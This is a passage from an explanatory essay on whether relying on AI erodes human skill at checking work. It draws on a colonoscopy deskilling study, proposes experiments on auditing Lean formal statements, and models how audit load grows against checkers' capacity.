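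The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth, or 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill before the AI arrived.

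But all the doctors started using AI, rather than a randomly chosen group of them, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but was slightly younger. After adjusting for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed.

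Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Another colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite effect, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". The Polish result is a good reason to test experts regularly without AI, but it is weak evidence for any particular rate of decline.

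If the effect is real, a simple explanation could be that doctors who have learned to wait for a marker search less thoroughly when it is absent. Zhou describes an experiment in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less over the screen when AI was marking the growths. Searching less would be a habit that doctors could probably unlearn, rather than a loss of medical knowledge.

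### How far this applies to proofs

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether using AI makes people worse at checking proofs or formal statements. The Trio experiment is probably the closest guide for newcomers, because debugging and reading a definition both require a person to work out what code does, whatever its name suggests. The colonoscopy study is less relevant because a doctor has to spot something in a moving picture, while an auditor can take an hour to think about whether a definition works when n is 0.

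Researchers could run a direct experiment fairly cheaply, because the 291 corrected statements in Formal Conjectures already exist in faulty and repaired versions. They could teach two groups of students to write Lean proofs, one with an AI prover and one without, then ask both groups to find the faults without help, and repeat the test a year later. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

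The hardest part of a year-long study might be keeping the control group from using AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The study would need supervised tests and some way of recording how much AI each student used.

### Who will train as a checker

Even if AI harmed no one's skill at checking, there could be fewer checkers because fewer people chose to train. Enrolment figures can't yet show how the announcements of autumn 2026 affected that choice, since most students who started a degree that autumn had applied months earlier. Doctoral applications and entry-level posts may show an effect sooner, but they also depend on university budgets. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 won't be an experienced referee for several years.

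The main evidence so far of a change since the autumn is what mathematicians say, and some of them are worried. Vamsi Pritham Pingali said that young researchers had little time to adapt, which suggests that some may lose the problems they were training on. Vaishnavi Sundararajan questioned whether ordinary academics would have access to systems like OpenAI's, The Indian Express reported. If they don't, students at poorer universities may find it harder to learn to work with these systems and check their output.

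On 11 October 2026, China launched the Yau Laboratory Alliance for Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua University. According to The Indian Express, the alliance brings together eight institutions and aims to build a network of more than 1,000 scientists, who will work on AI models for mathematics, on formalising proofs and on generating conjectures. This could add many people who can read formal statements, as well as more statements that need reading.

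### Proof assistants as teachers

There is also a good case that formal proof will create more checkers than AI removes. A student who works on paper may wait a week to learn that a step is wrong, while Lean responds in seconds. If a student proving that the sum of two even numbers is even writes 2a + 2b = 2a, Lean rejects the step, and the student has to work out why. Working out errors like this seems to have helped the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study, and Lean's feedback is far more reliable than that of a chat program that gives the right answer half the time.

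Students lose this benefit when an AI agent writes the proof, because the agent gets the error messages and the students see only the finished file. Proving theorems also doesn't necessarily teach people to audit statements, since Lean can't detect that a definition doesn't match the intended concept. Teachers could address this by having students test definitions. For example, if a definition of "even" mistakenly included every number, a student who tried to prove that 3 is not even would soon find the mistake.

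Teaching material already exists. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes cover misleading statements as well as proofs, Terence Tao has written a textbook with Lean exercises, and *Logical Foundations* teaches similar skills in Rocq. The existence of this material does not show that the courses produce good auditors.

Formalisation has also attracted people who might never have refereed a mathematics paper. Some compiled the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and others wrote checkers for the Lean Kernel Arena. These volunteers are very useful for running checks, which they can do without knowing what an automorphic form is, but few people can tell whether a definition of an automorphic form is right.

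Part of that work may still be easier to teach than research mathematics. Most of the errors corrected in Formal Conjectures arose in translation, often from a default value, a missing condition or an overlooked small case. A student could practise looking for these without being able to prove the conjectures. But someone who checks the formal statement of Hartshorne's conjecture has to know what it means for a vector bundle to split, which a short course in common Lean mistakes won't teach.

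### When output rises and skill falls

The combined effect depends on how fast the audit load grows compared with people's capacity to handle it. To illustrate with assumed rather than measured rates, suppose the output that needs auditing grows by 50% a year while capacity shrinks by 5% a year. The ratio of load to capacity then rises by 58% in one year (1.50/0.95 ≈ 1.58). If capacity instead grows by 10% a year, the ratio rises by 36%.

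The table shows what happens if the rates continue and the ratio starts at 1:

| Change in capacity each year | Ratio after one year | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 5% | 1.58 | 9.8 |
| Stays the same | 1.50 | 7.6 |
| Grows by 10% | 1.36 | 4.7 |
| Grows by 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, growth in output matters much more than loss of skill. After five years, output growth alone multiplies the ratio by 7.6, and the shrinking capacity raises it by a further 29%. A sudden loss of a fifth of all capacity, about the size of the drop in the Polish study, would raise the ratio only as much as about seven months of output growth.

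Skill can also affect how many errors people miss, even if they read as much as before. Suppose 14% of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, the minimum rate in the audited sample from Formal Conjectures. If people read all 1,000 and catch 67% of the errors, as Oertel and colleagues' participants did with unfamiliar code, they miss about 46 of the 140 errors. If a loss of skill reduced the catch rate to 57%, they would miss about 60. If skill stayed the same but the number of statements rose to 1,500, the 500 unread statements would contain another 70 errors, bringing the total missed to about 116. With both changes, the total would be about 130.

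The figures come from different kinds of work, so only the comparison is informative. The comparison also gives every statement equal weight, though people would presumably read the most important ones first. For a statement that somebody is sure to read, the growth of output matters much less and the reader's skill much more. The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem noticed that it was a bit too weak, but a less knowledgeable committee with as much time might have approved it.
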